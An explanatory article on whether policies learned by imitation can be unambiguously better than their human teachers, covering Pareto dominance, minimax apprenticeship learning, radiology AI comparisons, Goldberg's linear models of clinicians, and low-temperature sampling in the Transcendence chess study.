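# Can a Learned Policy Be Unambiguously Better Than Its Human Teachers, and How Would One Show It?

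## What does it mean for a machine to learn from human teachers?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of people doing it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easy to show but hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The usual aim is to match the people in the recordings, but some systems that learned from people have done better than most people at the same task, and a few researchers have made that their explicit goal. This raises the questions of how a learner can surpass its teachers and how anyone could show that it had.

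### One small task and its vocabulary

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to a target on a screen 300 times. The target was a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point, and the software logged the cursor's position 100 times a second. Each recorded movement is a *demonstration*, and the person who made it is a *teacher* (much of the literature says "demonstrator" or "expert"). The quality of the demonstrations varied a lot. Some were a coarse lunge followed by a careful correction, others were a single smooth sweep, and outliers in both position and time were common.

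A *policy* is a rule that takes the current situation and returns an action. For the cursor, the situation is its position, velocity and acceleration, and the action is the next small movement. A person moving the mouse also follows a policy, although nobody can write it down.

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy out of demonstrations. The engineer cuts each recording into pairs, a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. With $N$ such pairs, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that makes this number as small as possible:

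$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is a number that is small when the policy gives high probability to what people did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes the expert acts optimally.

The formula does not include whether the cursor reaches the target. Judging that requires a *reward* or a *cost*, a number that grades behaviour; higher rewards and lower costs are better. Time taken and jerkiness are obvious costs for the cursor. Ziebart and colleagues used sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, measured both along the line to the target and across it. People presumably trade off such costs when they point, since faster movements tend to be rougher, but the recordings do not contain the weights they put on each.

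*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, with or without demonstrations to start from. The cursor wanders badly at first, and the training algorithm strengthens whichever movements earned more reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that this often takes thousands or millions of steps, whereas imitation gets a direct signal from the recordings. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning for contests, in which the policy plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Pointing has no opponent, but if two cursors raced for the same circle, every improvement in one would give the other a harder rival to practise against.

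*Ground truth* is the correct answer, as distinct from the answer people gave. The two hardly differ for the cursor, because it is either inside the circle or not. They can differ more for medical scans, because a radiologist's report is an opinion about whether a patient has cancer. A tissue sample is much closer to the fact.

### Why copying looks like a ceiling

Suppose 100 recordings include the same situation, in which the cursor is closing fast on the target. In 60 of them the person brakes too late and overshoots, in 35 too early, and in 5 at the right moment. The policy with the lowest loss reproduces those proportions, so it brakes well one time in twenty. If the engineer makes it always take its most probable action, it overshoots every time. A policy that always braked well would have a very high loss, because it would give no probability to what 95 of the 100 recordings show,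 so training on this objective pushes the policy away from the better behaviour.

According to Ziebart and colleagues, behavioural cloning can at best teach a learner the most common action among several noisy teachers. In practice it can do worse. A small steering error takes the cursor somewhere no teacher went, and because the demonstrations give no guidance there, the next error is larger. This is why *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say the limit on imitation learners often confuses newcomers. They answer that such a learner is "by design" not generally intended to outperform its expert, though some exceptions add other mechanisms to the copying.

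Yet there are results on the other side. The policy that Ziebart and colleagues trained on the cursor recordings was no worse than 78% of the human demonstrations they had held back for testing, on every one of their cost measures at once. A larger case comes from radiology. *RADAR* describes a model that learned to read abdominal CT scans from more than 400,000 examinations and the clinical reports that went with them, with no further labelling by hand. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 out of 26 radiologists in a reading test, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. (The 26 need not have written any of the reports, so this is not strictly a pupil beating its own teachers. But the material it learned from was the ordinary written output of their profession.)

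Following the plurality action also limits a policy less than it seems from the braking example, where most people made the same mistake. If most people are right in most situations, and they make their mistakes in different situations, a policy that always takes the plurality action will make fewer mistakes than any one of them.

What the designers supply besides the demonstrations also matters. In plain behavioural cloning they supply nothing. Ziebart and colleagues list measurable features and say that less of each is better, but not how much each one matters. Other researchers have people rank the demonstrations, which can let a learner match or pass the best one. In reinforcement learning the designers supply a score for the outcome, so the policy can improve even where every teacher was poor. A policy that beats its teachers after training on the true outcome is much easier to explain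 than one that does so from the demonstrations alone.

### Being better and being shown to be better

A policy is better than a person at a task if, by a stated measure, it would do better on average across the situations it will face. This can be true even if no one has checked. Showing it requires a sample of situations, a way to score the outcomes, and people who did the same task under known conditions.

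Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, similarly distinguishes performance on a test from the capability behind it. The share of mazes a system solves in a test is performance, while the largest maze it can reliably solve is closer to capability and, unlike the share, should not change when the examiner adds easier mazes. Two systems that both score 99% may have very different abilities if the test was too easy to separate them. Burden also considers an imaginary version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, that could defeat a champion but would lose to an amateur. A match against the champion would not reveal this weakness. For Burden, the point of an evaluation is to predict how a system will do in future cases, so a winning score is evidence of superiority only to the extent that it predicts more wins.

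A policy can also be better than its human teachers even if no one can show it. Suppose examiners use radiologists' readings as the answer key for a set of scans, and a model finds a tumour that all the radiologists missed. The examiners would mark that finding as an error. Because the best possible score under that key is perfect agreement with the radiologists, the test could never show that the model is more skilled than they are.

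### Better than whom?

"Better than human" does not specify which humans. A person who makes the claim may have any of these opponents in mind:

- the average teacher;
- the best teacher, going by that person's average over many attempts;
- every single demonstration, including the best teacher's luckiest attempt;
- the teachers voting together, so that some individual mistakes cancel;
- the best living human, who may never have taught the system anything;
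- humans with tools and time, such as a doctor with the patient's history and a colleague to consult.

Suppose three people take 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds on average to reach the circle. A policy that always takes 0.9 seconds is faster than the average teacher (1.1 seconds) and slower than the best one, although it still beats the best teacher's slower attempts. The list also has no fixed order from weak to strong, because a vote among the teachers can be more accurate than the best teacher, or less accurate if most of them share a misconception.

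Chess has the longest record of such comparisons. Engineers wrote most of the early programs by hand, so these were not learned policies, but the choice of opponent matters in the same way. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* ranks ability relative to people and gives dates for chess programs. A home computer in 1991 was about level with a strong amateur. Programs reached the level of exceptional players just before 1996, and by 2006 they always won. The next step on the scale is "efficient", where human advice no longer improves the machine's play. Arbital places chess near that step only around 2016, when teams of a human and an engine were starting to lose to engines alone, though the page marks this claim as needing a citation. If the date is roughly right, then for some years the machine was better than any human, but a human with a machine was better still.

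In medicine, the result of a single study can depend on which doctors the AI is compared with. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system against 62 radiologists on 400 prostate scans. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up provided the correct diagnoses. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The system scored 0.91 and the pool of radiologists 0.86. At a threshold where both detected the same share of cancers, the system raised 50.4% fewer false alarms.

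Saha and colleagues then compared the system with the readings that hospitals had made in routine practice, where radiologists had the patient's history and could consult their peers. The advantage disappeared. At equal sensitivity (96.1% of cancers caught), the system correctly cleared 68.9% of the patients without significant cancer and routine practice cleared 69.0%. They report that they could not confirm the system was "non-inferior", meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is a little odd, since the interval they give has the system at worst 4 percentage points behind, within the allowed 5. They conclude overall that the system was comparable to routine care. The second comparison also used all 1,000 test cases instead of just the 400, but the change in comparison group is the most likely reason for the different result. The first comparison was against the radiologists'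 average, so it doesn't show whether the best of the 62 did better than the system. In the RADAR reading test, the three radiologists who beat the model were all senior.

The gap between two groups of doctors can be larger than the gap between one of those groups and a general-purpose AI model. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that on 50 difficult cases, board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that by November 2025 a newer model had overtaken the trainees but was still well short of the certified radiologists. Whether AI had passed "radiologists" on this test by then therefore depended on which group it was compared with.

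Whether a model beats humans depends on the measure as well as the opponent. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the same team's second version of the test, which has 200 cases. The strongest model was nearly level with the human experts in the share of correct diagnoses. The team's main score, however, gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts the same number for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". On that score, the experts earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model earned 758. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rankings have probably changed, but the two measures could still give different results.

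The same difficulty is sharper in a follow-up to the prostate study, Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (2026), which tested a newer version of the system on two groups of men who had come for screening. In one group, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. That is an improvement only to someone who thinks finding the extra cancers is worth the extra biopsies, and patients and doctors can reasonably disagree about that. In the other group, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies, which is close to Pareto dominance, an improvement that nobody has a reason to dispute.

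## What would make a policy unambiguously better than its teachers?

A policy that Pareto-dominates a teacher is at least as good however anyone weighs one performance measure against another, so dominance is a natural reading of "unambiguously better". Researchers also use weaker standards, and a policy can meet one and fail another. For example, suppose three people each guide a robot arm to a cup, and an engineer records how many seconds each movement takes and how jerky it is (lower is smoother). Four policies then do the same task.

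| | Seconds | Jerk | Sum | Demonstrations it matches or beats on both costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 10 | 8 | 18 | |
| Teacher B | 14 | 4 | 18 | |
| Teacher C | 20 | 12 | 32 | |
| Teachers' average | 14.7 | 8 | 22.7 | |
| Policy P | 9 | 7 | 16 | A, C |
| Policy Q | 9 | 4 | 13 | A, B, C |
| Policy R | 12 | 9 | 21 | C |
| Policy S | 14 | 7 | 21 | C |

### Better than the average

The weakest standard is a better expected score on one scale that everyone accepts. If everyone agrees that a second is exactly as bad as a point of jerk, a lower sum of the two is better. By this standard, all four policies beat the teachers' average, and P and Q beat every teacher.

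People rarely agree on how many seconds a point of jerk is worth. P is 5 seconds faster than teacher B but 3 points jerkier, so anyone who thinks a point of jerk is worth more than 5/3 of a second would prefer B. For example, someone who counts each point as 2 seconds would give P a total of 23 and B a lower, better total of 22.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the need to agree on a rate. They assumed that designers can list the features that matter and can say that more of each is better, but cannot say how much each one matters. They then looked for the policy with the largest advantage over the teacher under the least favourable weights:

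$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \left[\, w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E \,\right]$$

Here $\mu(\psi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy $\psi$ collects on average, and $\mu_E$ is the same list for the teacher, averaged over the demonstrations. The weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $w\cdot\mu$ is the sum of the feature amounts, each multiplied by its weight. The least favourable weights put all the weight on the feature where the policy gains least over the teacher, so the inner minimum equals that gain.

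For costs, a gain is a reduction. P is 5.7 seconds faster than the teachers' average and 1 point less jerky, so its guaranteed advantage is 1, while Q's is 4. R fails because it is 1 point jerkier than the average, although it passed when everyone weighed the two costs equally.

The value $v^*$ is never negative. For any fixed weights, the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the teacher. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of the two choices in the formula doesn't affect the value, so there must be a single policy that is no worse than the teacher under all the weights. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations and training rounds, their algorithm returns with high probability a policy worth at least the teacher's value plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

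They tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One "expert" drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. An earlier algorithm, which matches the expert's features, reproduced the expert's rate of 2.23 collisions per second exactly. Their algorithm drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. It did the same when given no expert, so the improvement in this case came entirely from the designers' knowledge that collisions are bad.

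Beating the teachers' average is still a rather weak guarantee when the teachers vary in quality. Policy S beats the average of A, B and C under every weighting, but only because C was so slow and jerky. With equal weights, S is worse than both A and B. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, add that what a person finds acceptable can change between demonstrations, for instance with fatigue or the weather. A policy that is good enough on average may then fall short of what the person wanted on a particular occasion.

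### Better than each demonstration

Ziebart and colleagues therefore compare the policy with every demonstration separately. Write $f_k(\xi)$ for the amount of cost feature $k$ in the policy's behaviour $\xi$, and $f_k(\tilde\xi_i)$ for the amount in demonstration $i$. The behaviour dominates the demonstration if $f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi_i)$ for every feature. Their Theorem 1 states that its total cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under the teacher's own weights, whatever those are. The proof takes two lines:

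$$f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi_i)\ \text{and}\ w_k\ge 0\ \text{for every } k \;\Longrightarrow\; w_k f_k(\xi)\le w_k f_k(\tilde\xi_i)\ \text{for every } k$$

$$\Longrightarrow\; \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi)\le \sum_k w_k f_k(\tilde\xi_i)$$

The weights can be different for every demonstration, because the argument doesn't depend on their values. Even if Teacher A was in a hurry and C was worried about spilling the coffee, Q is at least as good as each of them by that person's own standard. Conversely, if a policy is worse than a demonstration on even one feature, someone who cares only about that feature will prefer the demonstration. So a policy is no worse than a demonstration under all non-negative weights exactly when it dominates that demonstration.

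Shah and colleagues note that the cost can also be a weighted sum of transformed features, as long as each transformation preserves the order of the feature's values. This covers a teacher who hardly notices the difference between 9 and 10 seconds but hates waiting for 20.

Theorem 1 requires only "no worse", which Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, call weak dominance. The usual definition of Pareto dominance also requires a strict improvement in at least one feature. Without that condition, an exact copy of a demonstration would dominate it and count as superhuman, even though the copy is no better on any feature.

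Requiring an improvement in every feature would be too strict, since Q would then fail against B, whose jerk it only equals. This requirement can also rule out most pairs that meet the usual definition. *GPDPO* (2026) reports training runs in which a small language model earned separate rewards for the correctness and length of its answers. Of the 52,421 pairs of answers that met the usual definition, only 6,374, about one in eight, had one answer that was better on both rewards.

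Dominating every demonstration is a lot to ask, so Ziebart and colleagues also define a graded version. A policy is *γ-superhuman* if

$$P\big(f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \text{for every } k\big)\ \ge\ \gamma$$

where $\tilde\xi$ is a demonstration drawn at random from the human population. If A, B and C were the whole population, P would be superhuman for two demonstrations in three and Q for all of them. The 78% on the cursor task is a γ of this kind, and in each of the remaining recordings the human did better on at least one of the six costs, perhaps by a hair. Because γ ignores the size of a shortfall, Ziebart and colleagues train on subdominance, which measures it.

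The percentage of demonstrations a policy dominates depends partly on how many each teacher recorded. Suppose teacher C records another 97 attempts identical to the first. P now dominates 99 recordings out of 100, although neither P nor the best teachers have changed. A policy can even have a high γ and perform below average. If two teachers score (10, 10) and a third scores (1, 1), a policy at (9, 9) dominates two demonstrations in three but is worse than the average, (7, 7), on both costs. The standard implies all the weaker ones only at γ = 1. It would be useful to compare γ with how often one human recording dominates another. In the robot-arm example, teacher A matches or beats C and, trivially, A's own recording, so A gets the same two thirds as P, even though P beats A on both costs.

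Ziebart and colleagues use the phrase "unambiguously better" more loosely than Theorem 1 supports. Their abstract applies it to behaviour that is "Pareto dominant or minimally subdominant", which includes a policy that comes as close to dominance as it can but falls short. Such a policy may well be an improvement, but someone with reasonable weights could still prefer one of the teachers.

Luck also complicates the comparison. If the arm sometimes slips through no fault of the person guiding it, one recording is a poor measure of how well that person performs. Ziebart and colleagues would then compare expected costs, estimated from repeated attempts by the same person. They leave the case of only a few attempts per person to future work.

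### Which features are on the list?

All of this assumes that designers can list the costs and know that less of each is better. Sometimes the direction is unclear. For a car, neither more nor less speed is always better. Designers can get around this by scoring the distance from a target such as the speed limit, but then they have to choose the target. If they don't know the direction at all, Syed and Schapire advise listing both the feature and its negative. Doing that for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and their algorithm can then only mimic the teacher. The same happens with dominance, because a policy that must be no higher and no lower than a demonstration on some feature has to match it exactly on that feature.

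A missing feature is a more serious problem, because the comparison will not reveal it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated cars that plan for their own safety, speed and comfort, and account for how human drivers will react. As the planning improved, such cars began to cut people off. In one simulation, the car merges into a small gap and forces the driver behind it to brake.

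Sun and colleagues added a cost for discourtesy, which is the amount by which the car's manoeuvre makes things worse for the other driver than they would have been in some reference case, such as the car not being there. They then asked whether human drivers care about this too. Using 100 real lane changes from a California highway, they fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it, and used each to plan 53 other lane changes. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had actually done. (An extra term can improve the fit to the training data for no good reason, so the result on the held-out lane changes is the one that counts.)

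This is evidence that the teachers cared about something the original list left out. A policy could beat such drivers on speed, comfort and safety and still drive worse by their own standards. In the robot-arm example, suppose a colleague is working at the same table and we add a third cost for getting in that colleague's way. Each teacher scores 1, and Q, which sweeps straight across the table, scores 10. Q no longer dominates any teacher. With equal weights, Q now totals 23 while A and B total 19 each, so the ranking has flipped. Theorem 1 is still true, but it applies only to the costs on the list.

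Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect that the missing features will not stay where the teachers left them. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, all limited by a shared constraint such as time or space, and a robot optimises only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute the robot does not optimise ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one it does optimise, so the optimisation would not be finished.

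They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but optimise only the first two because the others are hard to measure. The total benefit rises for a while and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. A further theorem shows that the total falls below any chosen level if the attributes left out have far enough to fall and, roughly, if gains elsewhere cannot make up for ever larger losses in one attribute.

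The model assumes that the robot optimises its objective as far as possible, but a policy that goes only slightly past its teachers may stay in the early stretch where the total is still rising. Staying close to human behaviour also helps limit costs that nobody thought to list. That protection presumably weakens as the policy moves further from what people do, and a large improvement on the listed costs often requires such a move. The objection matters much less for the cursor task than for driving, because it is hard to think of an important cost that the cursor task's six features miss.

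Each feature added to the list makes dominance rarer, so the obvious remedy of lengthening the list has a drawback. Allmendinger and colleagues calculated the odds for two randomly chosen options compared on $m$ independent features with no ties. A given option wins on all of them with probability $1/2^m$, and either option could be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$. That is 1/2 for two features, 1/32 for six and about one in half a million for twenty. They also generated random optimisation problems, in which the share of options that no other option dominated was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty.

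Real features are seldom independent, and when they rise and fall together dominance becomes more common. Ziebart and colleagues observe that a cursor movement with less squared velocity than a demonstration often has less squared acceleration too, so their six costs are a weaker test than six independent ones would be. (A trained policy is also not a random draw.)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes the list of criteria to its limit by treating performance in each possible environment as a separate criterion. It proves that no policy dominates any other if every environment a computer could simulate counts. If a rival policy does better in one environment, there is another where it does worse because it behaves differently.

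So whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the verdict. A short list makes dominance easy to achieve but is likely to miss something, while a long one may leave almost every comparison undecided. The best protection is probably to ask the teachers and the people affected what is missing from the list, and to settle it before testing the policy.

### When the teachers make opposite trade-offs

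Even with a perfect list, there may be no policy that dominates every teacher. To match or beat both A and B, a policy has to finish within 10 seconds with a jerk of at most 4. Q does this, but suppose the arm's motors needed at least 12 seconds to complete a movement that smooth. Then any policy as smooth as B would be slower than A. Adding demonstrations can only shrink the set of policies that dominate them all, and Ziebart and colleagues warn that this set "can become empty".

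Dominating all the demonstrations is also a strange target, because the policy has to be as fast as the most reckless teacher and as gentle as the most timid one, which no single teacher ever was. Even with one expert, dominating a bad teacher can mean keeping whatever the teacher was extreme at. In Syed and Schapire's simulator, besides the expert that crashed on purpose, there was one that drove at top speed and ignored collisions, of which it had 1.1 per second. Their algorithm kept the top speed and cut the collisions to 0.5 per second, which is an improvement on the expert by any weighting of the listed features. But the policy they trained with no expert drove at medium speed and hit nothing, and nearly everyone would rather ride in that car.

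Dominance does not rank two policies when each is better on some measure. Critics can fairly call this a weakness, since someone still has to decide which policy to use. But the missing ranking is informative, because people who weigh time and jerk differently do disagree about P and B. A partial ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked, keeps that disagreement visible, while a single weighted score hides it in the choice of weights.

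In *Reason and Justice*, Amartya Sen distinguishes a *maximal* option, which is not worse than any other, from an *optimal* one, which is at least as good as every other. Among P and the three teachers, P and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen argues that reasoning can legitimately end in a partial ordering like this one.

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, applied this idea to algorithms that train neural networks. They compared three algorithms on eight test problems, by the loss each reached in a fixed time and the time each took to reach a fixed loss. If the two criteria disagreed about a pair of algorithms, they left that pair unranked. They then looked at which partial orderings were typical of the eight problems and which were unusual, so a user can see where the evidence supports a preference.

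Forcing a complete ranking also has drawbacks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines rankings of older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using accuracy, speed and length of output. When each model's ranks on the three measures were averaged, adding one more model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. Comparing each pair of models by majority voting across the measures avoids this but often produces cycles. Adding a model cannot reverse a dominance verdict, because that verdict depends only on the two options compared. However, the paper also shows that majority voting works well when the measures order the models in a sufficiently regular way. One such regularity held across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures checked.

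Options can also be compared under some weightings of the criteria, rather than just one or all of them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes methods that count one option as better only if it ranks higher under every set of preferences consistent with what the decision-maker has said. Another kind of method counts an option as better if it wins on most criteria, unless it is much worse on one of them.

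The first approach settles the robot arm case that dominance left open. Suppose the arm's users disagree about the exact exchange rate between jerk and time, but all accept that a point of jerk is worth at most 1.5 seconds. Teacher B is preferable to P only when a point is worth more than 5/3 seconds, so P is better than B under every user's weighting. P also dominates A and C, so for these users it is better than all three teachers, even though it does not dominate B.

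## Can imitation alone produce something better than every teacher?

The oldest evidence that an imitator can outperform its teacher comes from clinical psychology. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient was, using only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg checked these ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis, which are also human judgments and so a less reliable ground truth than a tissue sample. He measured *validity*, the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they agree more closely.

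He then fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, predicting them as a weighted sum of the 11 scores. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, so it was behavioural cloning with a very simple model. The psychologists had an average validity of .28 and the equations .31. Of the 29 equations, 25 beat the psychologist they imitated. Even when he built the equations from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

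His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate a profile differently from an identical one the week before, and such random fluctuations can only lower validity. An equation gives the same profile the same rating every time. But it leaves out any pattern the psychologist noticed that a weighted sum can't express, such as two scores that matter only in combination.

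### When a model beats its judge

To work out which effect is larger, Goldberg used an identity from earlier research on judgment. Rescale the diagnoses $Y_e$ and one psychologist's ratings $Y_s$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then split each into a part that a weighted sum of the test scores can predict and a remainder:

$$Y_e = R_e\,\hat Y_e + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;E_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = R_s\,\hat Y_s + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;E_s$$

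The hats mark the predictable parts and $E$ the remainders, all rescaled in the same way. $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores. $R_s$ is the correlation between the ratings and the equation fitted to them. The remainders are uncorrelated with the scores, so multiplying the two lines and averaging leaves only two terms in the psychologist's validity:

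$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $G$ is the correlation between the two predictable parts and $C$ the correlation between the two remainders. The fitted equation outputs only $\hat Y_s$, so its validity is $r_m = G R_e$. Subtracting gives the model's advantage:

$$\Delta = r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The term in $G$ is the model's gain from consistency, and the term in $C$ is its loss from leaving out insight that no weighted sum captures. If a psychologist has some linear skill but no such insight ($C = 0$), the model does better unless the psychologist is already perfectly predictable. For the average psychologist, the gain was .072 and the loss .046, a net gain of .026, which is close to the models' actual lead of .03.

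Pooling the psychologists' ratings changed the result. Averaging all 29 ratings of each patient gave a validity of .35, while an equation fitted to those averages reached .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the equation had little left to remove. The equation's gain from consistency fell to .036, and its loss rose to .052.

The best of the 29 equations imitating the psychologists was more accurate than any of them. Its validity was .43, compared with .39 for the most accurate psychologist and a limit of .46 for any weighted sum of these scores. It imitated the third most accurate psychologist. The average equation and the pool both fell below .39. But nobody could have picked out the best equation without knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg tried to find the best judges from the ratings alone, by how predictable they were and by how closely they agreed with the pool,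 and neither method worked reliably.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind, on tasks from assessing heart disease to predicting stock prices and marathon times. On average, the model's validity was .07 higher than that of the person it imitated, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. They count the model as more accurate in 42 of 52 tasks, but their task-by-task list shows 35 gains, 6 ties to two decimal places and 11 losses. The gain was .12 over novices, who were mostly students, and .03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar distortions, the average gain rose to .23 and was larger for experts (.22) than for novices (.17). It is therefore fairly well supported that models tend to beat the people they imitate,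 but unclear whether experts benefit as much as novices. These averages also don't show how often a model beat the best judge in its study.

A model of this kind also reproduces any mistake a judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser's work on personnel decisions that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too.

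### Why exact imitation cannot win and a vote can

Goldberg's equations give one fixed answer for each patient, whereas a language model gives each possible answer a probability. Whether the model can beat its teachers depends on how the engineer turns those probabilities into a choice. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this and defines transcendence as the case where a model trained to imitate several experts earns a higher average reward than the best of them.

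Suppose there are $k$ teachers, and teacher $i$ gives answer $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. Each teacher contributes an equal share of the examples in every situation. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of these probabilities, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Drawing an answer from $\bar f$ is the same as picking a teacher at random and letting that teacher answer. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

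$$R(\bar f) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed its largest value, so under these assumptions a perfect imitator never beats the best teacher. A larger model or more data does not help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit.

The way out is to stop drawing answers in the proportions the teachers gave them. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, usually written $\tau$, which in the usual implementation raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the most common answer. The effect is easiest to see with two teachers who each make a different mistake more often than they make the right move:

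| | Wrong move A | Right move | Wrong move B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Teacher 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Exact imitation of both ($\tau = 1$) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The same model at $\tau = 0.1$ | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Each teacher usually chooses a wrong move here, but the right move is the one they both sometimes choose. Training was the same in the last two rows, so the whole improvement comes from how the model chooses afterwards. But low temperature favours the most common answer even when it is wrong, as with the late braking in the cursor example.

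Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the teachers, and the arithmetic of voting shows how large the benefit can be. Take five teachers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and who make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,5-j} \;=\; 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \;\approx\; 0.84$$

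If five teachers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a policy that follows the majority is right 84% of the time, more often than any of them. If all five make their mistakes on the same questions, the policy is right only 70% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, it is right 77% of the time.

Independent errors are not enough if the teachers are poor. Five independent teachers who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 32% of the time. This is less of a problem when there are many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers while the right votes all go to one. A majority vote can also do worse than an exceptional teacher. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time. Similarly,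 Goldberg's pool beat the typical psychologist but not the best one.

Averaging can also help with a single teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a teacher knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, a model trained on that teacher's answers will outperform the teacher at a low enough temperature. The random picks are spread over all the answers, so the best one remains the most common. Goldberg's equations average out one person's off days in much the same way.

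### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess in 2024. They drew on about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess site, to train small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. On rating scales of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The models received the moves and results but no ratings, rules or view of the board.

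The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, which they had first rated on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they imitated, as the linearity argument predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players even at low temperature.

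Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model with the limit of 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weaker players tend to lose. They play sensibly until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is rare, so low temperature removes it.

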